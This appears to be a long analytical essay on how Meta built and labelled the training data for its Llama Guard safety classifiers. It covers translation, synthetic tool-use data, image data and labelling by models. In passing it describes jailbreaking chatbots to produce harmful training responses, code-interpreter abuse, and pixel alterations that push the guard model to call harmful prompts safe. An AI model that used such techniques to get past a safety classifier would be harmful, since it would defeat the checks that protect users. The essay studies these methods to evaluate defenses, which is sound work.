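Some of the best evidence about transfer comes from Vietnamese and Indonesian, which Meta doesn't officially support. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for both languages, but not for Thai, which Meta does support. Llama Guard 3-8B scored 0.890 in Vietnamese and 0.915 in Indonesian. Of the seven supported languages in the table, only French did better.

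Either the model's abilities transfer well to languages outside the training data, or Meta trained it on Vietnamese and Indonesian without listing them. Meta had test conversations in both languages, so it had evidently collected some safety data in them and may have used part of it for training.

In the card for Llama Guard 3-1B, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 3 1B* page, Meta describes the multilingual data in almost the same words as for the 8B model. The 1B model's F1 was only 0.004 lower than the 8B model's in French, but it was 0.085 lower in Thai and 0.191 lower in Hindi, where it was 0.680. If both models were trained on the same multilingual data, these differences come largely from the 1B model's smaller base model.

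But Fedorov and colleagues give the 1B model's Hindi score as 0.815, which would reduce the loss to 0.056. They don't explain the discrepancy. The 8B model's scores are identical in the two documents for every language both cover, so the test set probably stayed the same and Meta changed either the smaller model or the way it ran it. The smaller model seems to lose more in Hindi than in French, but the size of the difference depends on which document is right.

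### Human writing and translation in version 4

For Llama Guard 4, Meta added multilingual data "written by expert human annotators and translated from English", according to the model card reposted on Hugging Face. Meta combined this with the version 3 data but doesn't give the size of either, so the overall share of human-written data could have gone up or down. In Meta's tests, versions 3 and 4 had the same multilingual F1 score.

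The wording most naturally describes two batches, one written by experts and one translated. Meta doesn't say whether a person or a program did the translating, or what exactly the experts wrote. If they wrote whole conversations, people wrote the chatbot's side too, which would be a first in Llama Guard's documented text data. If they wrote only the prompts, a model probably supplied the responses, as in version 1.

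On its *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page, NVIDIA mentions "human-annotated multilingual data" in a summary of the training data and gives the labelling method as human. Meta's card, which NVIDIA reproduces on the same page, doesn't identify who labelled the data, and NVIDIA's summary omits the translations. NVIDIA didn't develop the model, so its summary is weak evidence for a larger human role.

Using translation was something of a departure for Meta, which tried to avoid machine-translated data when it trained the Llama 3 chatbots, except for mathematical reasoning. Translated text can sound unnatural and carry over biases about names, gender and culture. Meta also didn't want the chatbots to see only tasks rooted in English-speaking culture.

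Unnatural wording matters less for a guard model, which reads conversations but writes only verdicts. The cultural problem remains. If Meta translated its existing English set, a German training example could be a question that an American crowdworker typed in 2021 and Llama's answer, both translated into German. It would teach the model the German words for familiar American provocations, but little about German extremist groups or local slang.

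*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests this difference on chatbots by comparing harmful English prompts with translations and with localised versions that refer to local groups, institutions or events. The localised prompts exposed failures that the translations missed. Translation was still useful, since the translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against four of the models, although Llama failed most often in English. The results support Meta's choice to combine translated data with data written in each language, though the study did not test guard models.

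Translation can also make a label wrong, because a literal translation may turn an English insult into something harmless or an innocent phrase into something offensive. *CultureGuard* (2025), on another multilingual guard model, warns that translation and cultural adaptation can change whether an example is safe, and translates examples back into English as a check. Meta doesn't mention checking its translations or relabelling them.

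Other developers have published more about similar data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's guard models, gives the total number of training examples (over 1.19 million), each language's share and the name of the translation model, Qwen-MT. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how language models translated its English data, with separate instructions for each of 46 languages on script, formality and natural phrasing. The Hindi instructions require Devanagari and forbid Latin letters, although people also type Hindi in Latin letters. A developer who reads this knows to test HaloGuard on such messages before relying on it in India. Meta gives developers no comparable information about where Llama Guard 4's multilingual data might be lacking.

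## Search results and code interpreters: the most synthetic data

Llama Guard 3-8B also had to check chatbots that use tools, which are programs a chatbot can use while preparing an answer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the Llama 3 chatbots to use three tools: the Brave search engine, an interpreter that runs Python code, and Wolfram Alpha, which does calculations. If a user asks who won last night's match, the chatbot writes a search query. Software sends the query to Brave and adds the results to the chatbot's input, and the chatbot uses them to write its answer. With the interpreter, the chatbot writes code, software runs it, and the chatbot reads the output before replying.

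The older English data contains no documented examples of search results or code interpreter use. The hh-rlhf prompts come from people talking to a plain chatbot, and Inan and colleagues mention neither when they describe the new answers.

Search can let a chatbot answer a harmful request with real information it would otherwise lack. For example, one prompt in Meta's search benchmark asks for a massage parlour in Calgary that offers sexual services. A chatbot can use search to supply a real name and address, whereas without it the chatbot probably knows of no such parlour and may invent one.

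Code is a bigger departure because it can do damage as soon as software runs it, whereas unsafe text normally does harm only if somebody acts on it. The code often runs on a machine owned by the company operating the chatbot. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Meta's security tests for language models, reports that the models studied complied with between 13% and 47% of requests to help attack an attached interpreter. The MLCommons taxonomy has no category for this, so Meta added Code Interpreter Abuse (S14), which it defines as responses that seek to abuse code interpreters, for example by making a system unavailable or by breaking out of the isolated environment in which the code runs.

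### Answers based on Brave Search

According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3-8B, the search data includes responses that Llama 3 wrote to "a collected and synthetic set of prompts". Llama 3 used results from the Brave Search API, which lets programs query Brave's search engine.

A model wrote some of the prompts, and Meta "collected" the rest, which probably means that people wrote them. Meta also reused data from Llama 3's safety fine-tuning for tool use, which came mainly from people. But Meta doesn't give the proportions, so people could have written very few of the prompts or almost all of them.

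Llama 3 wrote the search responses, but much of their content came from web pages, most of which people presumably wrote, so the responses are not purely synthetic. The content of Llama Guard's other English responses came entirely from what the model that wrote them had learned in training.

It's unclear whether the guard model's training data included the search results or only the question and the final answer. Meta's documented input format has messages from a user and an agent, with no separate place for a tool's output. If Meta left the results out, the guard model had to classify a claim about a living person without evidence of whether it came from a court report or the chatbot made it up.

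Meta used a similar procedure to teach Llama 3 itself to search. A model invented questions that needed a search and wrote the queries. Software ran the queries, and the model answered from the results. Meta then discarded about 30% of these examples because their queries wouldn't run or they had other formatting problems. Meta doesn't mention a similar filter for Llama Guard's search data.

### Prompts and responses from unnamed models

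For code interpreter abuse, Meta used a large language model (LLM) to write both safe and unsafe prompts. A "non-safety-tuned LLM" then wrote completions that complied with them. Meta calls the result synthetic training data and doesn't mention people writing any of it.

The code interpreter data is the clearest documented case in the Llama Guard family where models wrote both the prompts and the responses. People wrote the prompts in the original English data and probably some of those in the search data. A small doubt remains about the interpreter data as a whole, because the safety fine-tuning data that Meta reused for tools could have included some human-written requests to misuse an interpreter.

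Generating the data was an understandable choice, because real examples of people using tools can be slow to collect and may be unevenly distributed across tools, according to *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (2024), a review of the field. Attempts to abuse a tool are presumably rarer still. But Meta could have asked people to write the interpreter prompts, either its red team or annotators like those it relied on to teach Llama 3 to use tools properly. Those annotators chose between two versions of a message, or edited one when both were bad.

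Meta doesn't say that either model was a Llama. It names Llama 3 as the writer of the search responses just before it mentions "an LLM" and a "non-safety-tuned LLM", so the vaguer wording may be deliberate, or it may just be loose. A Llama most likely wrote the completions, and perhaps the prompts too, because Meta had plenty of Llama models without safety training, including its base models, and Llama models had written the responses for version 1. But describing Llama Guard's data as increasingly "Llama-made" still involves guessing about the part that models wrote most completely.

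### Why the second model had no safety training

An ordinary Llama 3 chatbot would have refused many of the unsafe prompts. Meta could have adjusted the chatbot's instructions until it stopped refusing, as Meta did for some of the version 3 data, but such instructions can produce odd role-play or disclaimers in the answers. A model that never learned to refuse doesn't need these instructions, so its answers are less likely to contain either.

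However, these answers may not resemble the ones Llama Guard has to catch in practice. A safety-trained chatbot that a user has tricked might comply only partly or give a warning first, while a model without safety training is more likely to just write the code.

The instruction to comply may cause a second problem. If every completion does what its prompt asks, a response is unsafe exactly when its prompt is, so the guard model could classify responses correctly by looking only at the prompts. Version 1's data contained hundreds of pairs that work against this shortcut, with a safe prompt and an unsafe response, and it also contained refusals. Meta describes no such mismatched pairs for the interpreter data. The older examples were still in the training set, so the model could learn from them to judge responses separately from prompts, but those examples weren't about code.

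### Safe examples close to the boundary

To reduce false positives, Meta focused the safe half of the interpreter data on examples "close to the boundary of what would be considered unsafe".

Meta's model card includes a harmless conversation that illustrates the idea, although the card uses it to show developers how to run the model and doesn't present it as training data. A user has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux, the ordinary term for stopping a program, and the chatbot explains the command. A classifier that reacted to the word "kill" would flag this conversation, just as it might flag the message about stealing the spotlight.

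If all the safe examples had been about cooking and all the unsafe ones about computers, the model could have separated them perfectly by treating anything about computers as unsafe. It would then have flagged much of a programmer's ordinary work. Safe examples that share the vocabulary and subject of the unsafe ones prevent this by making the model learn a finer distinction. Bhatt and colleagues built a test set on the same principle to measure how often chatbots refuse requests about computer security that only look malicious.

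The drawback is that labeling mistakes become more likely. A pancake recipe is easy to label, but two competent people may disagree about whether a script that uses most of a computer's memory is a problem. The answer also depends on the computer, and the guard model has no information about it.

### Large gains on Meta's own test

Meta tested the two tool categories separately, combining prompt and response classification.

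| Test | Model | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Llama Guard 2 | 0.749 | 28.4% |
| Search | Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.856 | 17.4% |
| Search | GPT-4 | 0.732 | 52.5% |
| Code interpreter abuse | Llama Guard 2 | 0.683 | 67.0% |
| Code interpreter abuse | Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.885 | 12.5% |
| Code interpreter abuse | GPT-4 | 0.636 | 90% |

The interpreter result is the largest improvement Meta reports for Llama Guard 3, and it comes mostly from fewer false alarms. Meta doesn't give the mix of safe and unsafe examples, but if they were equally common, Llama Guard 2 caught about 87% of the unsafe interpreter examples and Llama Guard 3 caught about 89%. On the same assumption, Llama Guard 3 also became better at finding unsafe material on search, where recall rose from about 77% to 88%.

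Llama Guard 2's F1 score of 0.683 is only slightly above the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging everything on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Raising the threshold for "unsafe" wouldn't have helped much, because the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.677 for Llama Guard 2, compared with 0.967 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 evidently learned from the new data a distinction that Llama Guard 2 could barely make.

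How useful that distinction is outside the test depends on where the test examples came from. Meta says only that the test set is internal. If it set aside part of the generated data for testing, as it had done with the English data, the same two unnamed models wrote the training examples and the test examples. Llama Guard 3 could then have scored higher by recognising patterns in their writing, such as a common way of phrasing an unsafe request. Any form of abuse that the prompt-writing model never produced would also be missing from both sets, so the test would not measure whether Llama Guard 3 could detect it.

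GPT-4's 90% false positive rate makes it more plausible that the training and test examples share a source. That rate would be very strange on ordinary programming questions, so the safe test examples must look a lot like abuse. Meta chose its safe training examples to look that way too. With an even mix of safe and unsafe examples, GPT-4 flagged both about equally often. Either the safe examples were extremely close to the boundary, or some of the "safe" labels were debatable. If the labels were debatable, Llama Guard 3's advantage came partly from having learned where Meta draws the boundary.

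The comparison was also uneven. Meta prompted GPT-4 with the MLCommons taxonomy, which doesn't include Code Interpreter Abuse, and Llama Guard 2 had not been trained on it. Meta doesn't say whether it added a definition of the category to either model's input. A developer could have added one in a minute, without new training data, and it would be useful to know how much of the gap that would have closed.

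This concern is weaker for search, because Meta had human-written prompts for measuring the safety of Llama 3's searches and could have tested the guard model on them. If it did, the smaller gain on search might reflect a harder, more realistic test. The training data might also explain it, since Meta mentions choosing borderline safe examples only for the code interpreter.

Tool use remained a weak point for Llama Guard 3, even in Meta's own tests. When judging responses, the model wrongly flagged 17.6% of the safe ones in the combined tool-use test, compared with 4.0% in ordinary English. For prompts, the rates were 12.6% and 5.7%. The model also did worse on responses than on prompts overall, with an F1 of 0.825 against 0.920. This gap is consistent with the model having learned to rely too much on the request, but long or technical answers could equally explain it.

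Meta published one other relevant result, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the next edition of its security tests. The largest Llama 3 model generated malicious code for 1% of the interpreter prompts, and adding Llama Guard 3 reduced this to zero. With so few failures, the guard model had very little to catch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a compliance rate of 10.4% for the same Llama 3 model on prompts of this kind, which would have made the test more demanding. A filter that blocked every request would also have scored zero. Meta expected real attackers to find ways around Llama Guard, and considered monitoring and a secure isolated environment essential.

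A stronger test than agreement with labels on generated text would run the code and check whether the answers Llama Guard flags are the ones that cause trouble. *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025), a benchmark for code interpreters hosted by AI companies, has a separate model judge both the chatbot's answer and the result of running the code. Llama Guard could be applied to the same conversations.

### What happened to the fourteenth category

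Meta left Code Interpreter Abuse out of the smaller and image-reading models it released two months later. Llama Guard 3-1B has only the thirteen MLCommons categories, and Meta tells developers who need the fourteenth to use the 8B model.

The compressed version, 3-1B-INT4, can still answer "S14", because the 20 tokens Fedorov and colleagues left it able to write include the numbers 1 to 14. But they mention only English and multilingual training data. They also trained it to imitate a larger guard model, which they identify in one passage as Llama Guard 3-8B, which had learned the S14 category, and in another as Llama Guard 2, which had not.

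*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) also lists thirteen categories. The model's training data includes text from the Llama Guard 3 training set, but the paper doesn't specify whether that text included the tool data. If it did, the interpreter examples would have needed new labels. Some could have moved to Non-Violent Crimes, which covers hacking, and others would have become "safe" because no remaining category covered them.

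The interpreter abuse category returned in Llama Guard 4 for text only, so its stated scope excludes conversations in which a user uploads a screenshot of code. The model card reposted by project-free-llama lists new multi-image and multilingual data but no new tool data. Any ability version 4 has to detect interpreter abuse probably comes from the examples that two unnamed models wrote for version 3 in 2024 or earlier, assuming Meta kept them when it blended the old datasets.

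Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for Llama Guard 3-8B. The main averages in the version 4 card cover only S1 to S13, and the card gives no separate score for S14, code interpreter abuse. A company that switches therefore can't tell from the card whether the false positive rate for S14 is still 12.5% or has gone back towards 67%.

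## Images: from one picture per prompt to several

Models wrote both the prompts and the responses in the training data for code interpreter abuse. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, people again wrote the prompts, at least those that came with pictures. A text-only guard model would miss much of the harm in conversations about pictures, because a question like "How do I make this?" is harmless with a photo of a cake but harmful with a photo of a pipe bomb.

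### Human prompts, model responses and dummy images

Chi and colleagues collected "human-created prompts paired with corresponding images" and had in-house Llama models write the responses. They used jailbreaking techniques to get harmful responses as well as harmless ones. The method was almost the same as for Llama Guard 1, except that the prompts now came with images and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, supplied some of the labels.

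"Human-created" describes the prompts but not necessarily the pictures, and a model may have helped write the prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta collected ordinary conversations about images for its chatbots. Annotators received pictures, many of them sampled from large datasets, and wrote conversations about them, sometimes by editing a model's draft. If Llama Guard's prompt writers worked the same way, a model drafted some of their prompts.

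Chi and colleagues also took text-only examples from the Llama Guard 3 training set and attached dummy images to them. They don't describe these images, which were presumably blank or meaningless. This gave them harmful and harmless conversations without having to find a picture for each. Models wrote some of the prompts in the Llama Guard 3 set, so the vision model's data may contain model-written prompts too, even if people wrote every prompt about a real picture.

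The final dataset has 22,500 prompt-image pairs for prompt classification and 40,034 examples for response classification, each with a prompt, a response and an image. Chi and colleagues give these totals right after mentioning the dummy images, so the totals probably include them. The paper doesn't make clear how many examples had only a dummy image, so real pictures could accompany nearly all of the examples or a small minority. Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, leaves out both the totals and the dummy images.

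The vision dataset's prompt total is about 1.6 times Llama Guard 1's 13,997 pairs, and its response total is about 2.9 times that number. The comparison is rough because Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of their pairs for evaluation, and Chi and colleagues don't say whether their totals include test data. The two vision totals may also overlap. If all 22,500 prompts appear again in the response data, many of them have more than one response, perhaps one harmless and one harmful.

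Chi and colleagues removed categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the category numbers, as Inan and colleagues had done for version 1. They don't mention another technique from version 1, which was to remove the violated categories and change the label to "safe". They also don't mention using rewritten policies that reverse the verdict. Unless some of the text-only examples included such changes, the vision model was trained less than its predecessors to follow a policy that a developer had edited.

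### Making the model look at the picture

A guard model can learn to ignore pictures if the words alone predict the label. Dummy images add to this risk, because the text determines the label of every example that contains one. Training examples in which the picture changes the label counter this, such as the same question paired with a picture of a cake and with a picture of a bomb.

*SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a more recent guard model, describes data of this kind. The model's developers paired unsafe pictures with both safe and unsafe text, and included pairs in which picture and text were both safe. They also split some harmful requests between picture and text so that each part looked harmless alone. Chi and colleagues write only that they chose a diverse range of prompt-image pairs covering all thirteen categories.

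Meta's documents also give different image sizes. According to the paper, the model rescales each picture into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. The card gives 224 by 224 pixels, which is 1/25 as many in total. At the smaller size, the model might not be able to read the label on a bottle, so it would learn little from an example that depended on the label. The paper's figure is more likely to be right, because Meta first trained the Llama 3 image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers, at 224 by 224, and the card's figure may have been copied from there.

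### Identifying a person in a picture

Llama Guard 3 Vision has a privacy rule that the text-only models lack. If a user uploads a photo of a real person and asks "What makes her famous?", any answer that tries to identify the person counts as unsafe, even if it gives the wrong name. Chi and colleagues include recognition "through any visual clue" in the rule, which would seem to cover reading a footballer's name off a shirt.

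This rule makes labelling easier in one respect, because labellers don't have to know who is in the photo. But Meta needed pictures of real people with answers that named them, preferably some correctly and some incorrectly. It also needed safe answers about similar pictures, such as a description of someone's coat or a refusal to guess a name. Without the safe answers, the model could learn to flag every answer about a photo with a person in it.

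In a text-only example, a user might ask what made Serena Williams famous, and the chatbot might answer that she won 23 Grand Slam singles titles. That answer is safe, even when Meta attaches a dummy image. The same answer is unsafe if the user uploads a photo of Williams and asks what made "her" famous, because the chatbot has identified her from the photo. The model has to learn to tell these cases apart.

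The model probably had to learn this rule from the labels alone. Under Privacy, the default policy in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation forbids "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", and a tennis champion's name doesn't fit that description. Chi and colleagues' definition of the category doesn't mention identification either, and they explain the rule in a separate note. A developer who wants a museum app to name the people in historical photographs therefore has no sentence to delete from the policy. Removing the Privacy category might work, but the app would also lose its protection against answers that reveal someone's home address.

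Chi and colleagues give the label only for the chatbot's answer, so it's unclear whether they also labelled the user's question as unsafe. Meta doesn't repeat the rule in the Llama Guard 4 card, but Llama Guard 4 reuses data from the vision model, so it may well have learned the rule anyway.

### "How do I buy this"

The vision model is much better at judging responses than prompts. Chi and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on an internal test set.

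| Task | Model | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classification | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 62.3% | 5.2% | 0.733 |
| Prompt classification | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 48.5% | 0.661 |
| Response classification | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 91.6% | 1.6% | 0.938 |
| Response classification | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 24.3% | 0.667 |

GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an example, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as an "unsafe" classification, which inflated its false positive rates.

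Chi and colleagues attribute the vision model's lower score to the ambiguity of prompts with pictures. In their example, a user asks "how do I buy this" and attaches a picture of several objects. If the picture shows a lamp and a bag of cocaine, the right label depends on which one the user means, which a labeller can't know. The chatbot's response usually removes the ambiguity. If it recommends a furniture shop, the response is safe whatever the user had in mind. Chi and colleagues recommend classifying the response in such cases.

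The text scores support this explanation. In English, Llama Guard 3-8B caught unsafe prompts about as often as unsafe responses, so prompts were no harder to catch when there were no pictures. But the vision model had fewer examples for classifying prompts than for classifying responses, which could account for part of the gap.

The mix of safe and unsafe examples doesn't explain why the model's F1 was lower on prompts than on responses. The published precision, recall and false positive rates imply that about 41% of the test prompts and 30% of the test responses were unsafe. If only 30% of the prompts had been unsafe, as with the responses, the F1 on prompts would have been slightly lower, at about 0.71. If the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, the training data probably also contained more safe examples than unsafe ones.

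Chi and colleagues don't say how they told labellers to handle ambiguous prompts. One labeller might mark a prompt unsafe if any object in the picture is illegal, while another might assume the user means no harm. The model would then learn from contradictory labels, and if the test set had them too, even an excellent model couldn't get a perfect score. The model's low recall and fairly low false positive rate on prompts suggest that it learned to treat most doubtful cases as safe.

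### The weakest category

For response classification, Chi and colleagues also report an F1 score for each category. The lowest is 0.698, for child exploitation, followed by 0.764 for Specialized Advice. The highest is 0.995, for Indiscriminate Weapons.

The law limits what a developer can collect for the weakest category, because possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that developers therefore can't train a classifier on them. Instead, they have to combine classifiers they can train legally, for related traits such as sexual activity and age. The base model probably couldn't make up for the missing images, since Meta scanned the Llama 3 training images for such material and also removed other sexual and violent pictures.

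But a lack of illegal pictures only partly explains the score, which measures how well the model judges written answers. A written answer can break this rule even when the picture is innocent, so Meta could have paired harmful text with ordinary pictures, or used text-only examples with dummy images. The category may also have had few examples, or the model may have confused it with Sex Crimes, which had the third-lowest score. Chi and colleagues say that the training data covers every category, but they don't say how they covered this one.

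### Several pictures at once

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision with only one image per prompt. Most of the multi-image examples added for Llama Guard 4 contain two to five images, according to the model card on Hugging Face. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 mostly on prompts with a few images, usually three, and warns that the model may perform differently with many more.

Several pictures can be harmful together even if each is harmless. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a camera and a bedroom, which can imply illegal surveillance. A guard model can't learn to make such connections from single pictures, or from multi-image examples in which one picture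 is obviously harmful and the others are irrelevant. Meta doesn't say whether the harm in its multi-image examples comes from one picture or from the combination.

Lv and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on 287 harmful combinations of images, and it caught only 16 (5.57%). This is weak evidence about the training data, because the images had no accompanying text and Meta says in its documentation that the model isn't designed to classify images alone. Most of the harmful examples in the wider dataset also used AI-generated pictures, which Llama Guard 4 doesn't support. Still, InternVL3-8B, a smaller general-purpose model, caught 81% of the harmful combinations, though it also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4's low score would make sense if Meta's multi-image training examples usually had text that revealed the harm.

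Meta doesn't disclose where the new pictures came from, whether a model generated any of them, or who wrote the accompanying prompts. In the same card, it does say that the new multilingual data came from expert annotators and translation. Meta says neither Llama Guard 4 nor Llama Guard 3 Vision supports AI-generated pictures. This suggests that the training pictures were mostly photographs and other human-made images, but it could also mean only that Meta hadn't tested the models on generated ones.

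It is harder to guess who wrote the prompts. People wrote them for the earlier vision data, and Meta may have continued this way, but other developers have since built image datasets with very little human writing. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used photographs from the internet and pictures from seven image generators, and had models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 write all the requests and responses. They produced 745,641 examples for response classification, almost 19 times as many as Chi and colleagues. Human reviewers checked 4,500 items and judged 94.3% correct.

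### Three parts text to one part images

Llama Guard 4 was trained on roughly three parts text-only data to one part data with pictures, but Meta doesn't say whether this ratio counts examples or tokens. The difference is large because pictures take up many tokens. In Meta's training data for Llama 3's vision abilities, a picture averaged 2,308 tokens and the text that went with it only 192.

Llama Guard examples have more text because they include the policy. Suppose each example has 700 tokens of text and each picture adds 2,308. (Llama 4 divides pictures up differently, so this is only an illustration.) If the ratio is measured in examples, one example in four has pictures. If it is measured in tokens, the share falls to about one in 14 when each of those examples has one picture, and about one in 34 when each has three.

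The ratio also may not reflect how much data Meta collected. Developers can repeat examples during training, so a small set of pictures could make up a quarter of the blend. It's unclear whether Meta counted the old text examples with dummy images as text or image data, or whether it removed the dummy images before reusing the examples.

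## Who or what decided the labels

The text and label of a training example can come from different sources. For Llama Guard 1, Meta's red team labelled responses that a Llama model had written. A model can also classify a person's question as safe or unsafe.

Meta's papers and model cards give these sources for the labels:

| Model | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Meta's red team |
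| Llama Guard 2 | Not stated, except that Llama 2 70B rewrote policies to reverse some labels |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | People and Llama 3 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Not stated |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | The output probabilities of a larger guard model |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | People or Llama 3.1 405B |
| Llama Guard 4 | Not stated |

Versions 2 and 3 changed the categories, which could have made some of the red team's original labels wrong. Meta doesn't say who or what corrected them, so a model may have decided some of the labels that later versions learned from, even for the English conversations from version 1.

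### Llama 3 as a labeller

Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models describes the labelling for Llama Guard 3-8B. Meta adjusted a language model's instructions to stop it refusing adversarial prompts, then used Llama 3 to label the responses. The responses needed labels because some could still be safe. For example, a model asked for a phishing email might still refuse, or give advice on spotting phishing instead of writing one.

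Meta then did "extensive cleaning" of the examples it had collected, using annotations from people and from Llama 3. Meta doesn't say whether every example got both kinds of annotation, how it resolved differences between them, or how many labels changed.

Meta compared human and model labels on prompts and found the human labels slightly better, especially on borderline prompts. It also found that prompts were much harder to label than responses, for both people and models. For example, a worried parent and someone planning a poisoning could both ask which cleaning products react dangerously with each other, and the labeller has to decide without knowing which of them is asking. With a response, the labeller can at least see what information the chatbot gave.

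It's hard to know how much weight to give this comparison, because Meta doesn't say how it judged which labels were more accurate. It needed a more reliable reference for both sets, such as the agreed verdict of several experts. Meta also says its "full iterative system" reduced the noise and produced more accurate labels, which suggests that people and Llama 3 together did better than either alone. It gives no comparison for responses, which is where it says it used Llama 3's labels.

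According to Meta's card for Llama Guard 3-8B, a language model wrote both safe and unsafe prompts for the code interpreter data. Meta doesn't say in the card who or what labelled these prompts. It may have used the simplest method, which is to label each prompt according to what the model was asked to write, without judging the prompt itself. But if the model was asked for an unsafe prompt and wrote a harmless one, that label would be wrong unless it was corrected during cleaning.

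### A labeller that may not have seen the pictures

For Llama Guard 3 Vision, Chi and colleagues write that the examples were "labeled either by humans or the Llama 3.1 405B model". Meta repeats this in the model card. Neither document gives the proportions or explains how the work was divided, for example whether people labelled the prompts and the model labelled the responses.

The wording suggests that each example had one labeller, in which case people didn't routinely check the model's labels. But this may be reading too much into one sentence.

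The version of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta released can only read text, so it is unclear how it would have labelled conversations about images. Meta had also built an experimental version that could process images and may have used that one, but Chi and colleagues don't mention it. Meta could also have given the text-only model a written description of each picture, or just the conversation. The text-only model could have labelled the text-only examples with dummy images, but Chi and colleagues mention the 405B model before they mention adding those examples, so it probably labelled conversations about real pictures too.

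If the labeller didn't have the picture, its labels for responses like "You can order it online" were guesses, because only the picture shows what "it" is. Many responses name the object, however, and can be labelled from the text alone.

One experiment by Chi and colleagues is consistent with labels based mostly on text. They altered the pixels of pictures to push the guard model towards answering "safe". After small alterations, the model classified 70% of harmful prompts as safe, up from 21%. For harmful responses, the share rose only from 6% to 22%, and to 27% with unlimited alterations. Chi and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the chatbot's words when it judges a response. Training on labels decided from the text alone would produce this reliance, but so would training on accurate labels if most of the responses were explicit enough to judge without the picture.

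### Learning from a larger guard's probabilities

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 instead got its labels through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Meta had removed parts of the model and stored its parameters less precisely so that it would fit on a phone. Fedorov and colleagues used distillation to recover some of the lost quality.

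Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to give the correct label a probability as close to 100% as possible. Distillation instead pushes a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives "unsafe" 70% and "safe" 30%, training pushes the student towards the same probabilities.

Fedorov and colleagues measure the difference between the two models with cross-entropy, which for one output token is normally

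loss = −Σₖ p_teacher(k) × log p_student(k)

Here k runs over the tokens the model could write next. For each token, the formula multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the student's. Training adjusts the student to minimize the average loss over the training data. If the teacher splits its probability 70/30 between two verdicts, a student that does the same has a loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A more confident student that splits 90/10 has a loss of 0.76, even though it favours the same verdict.

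Unlike a plain label, the teacher's probabilities show the student which examples are close calls and which other categories might apply. The teacher may also correct some bad labels. If an annotator marked a pancake recipe "unsafe", a teacher trained on thousands of other examples will probably still give "safe" a high probability.

Distillation improved F1 by 1.3 percentage points over standard fine-tuning on Meta's internal test data. This may be why the compressed model scored slightly higher in English than the uncompressed 1B model, at 0.904 against 0.899. If the gain in English was also 1.3 points, the compressed model would have scored about 0.891 without distillation. Fedorov and colleagues don't report how much the score varied between training runs, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

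It's also unclear whether the original labels were still used directly. The paper's distillation formula contains only the outputs of the student and the teacher. But elsewhere in the paper, Fedorov and colleagues describe ordinary training on the correct verdicts, and Meta may have combined the two methods.

Fedorov and colleagues name Llama Guard 2-8B as their model's teacher in one part of their paper and Llama Guard 3-8B in another, but Meta's model card for it mentions only Llama Guard 3-8B. The teacher was very probably Llama Guard 3-8B, because Llama Guard 2 lacked two of the student's categories and has no documented training data outside English. If so, the student learned some of Llama 3's judgments indirectly, since Llama 3 had labelled part of the teacher's training data.

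### When the writer, the labeller and the guard are related

By version 3, a Llama model could write a response and Llama 3 could label it. Meta trained Llama Guard 3-8B, which it built from Llama 3.1, on these labelled responses. Many developers use this guard model to check a Llama chatbot.

Related models may make the same mistakes, so a guard trained on Llama 3's labels could miss the errors that a Llama chatbot is likely to make. Suppose that Llama models wrongly treat two common medicines as safe to take together. If a Llama response in the training data gives this advice, Llama 3 would label it "safe" and the guard would learn to approve it. The guard would then let the same advice through when a Llama chatbot gave it to a user.

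Random labelling mistakes do less damage than a shared blind spot. If an annotator mislabels one example in twenty at random, a model can still learn the right rule from the other nineteen. A shared blind spot can affect every example on a subject, and more data from the same models would only reinforce it.

Most of the unsafe responses in the Llama Guard 3 data were probably unsafe by design, because Meta had stopped a model from refusing. Llama 3 can recognise bomb-making instructions as unsafe without subtle knowledge, whichever model wrote them. The risk of wrong labels seems greatest where the label depends on facts or local knowledge, as with medical advice, defamation, elections and regional slang.

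People also checked some of the data. An annotator without medical training might approve the advice about the medicines too, but a pharmacist wouldn't. Different people at least tend to make different mistakes. How much their checks helped depends on which examples they saw. If Meta sent them only the cases where Llama 3 seemed unsure, they would never have seen its confident mistakes.

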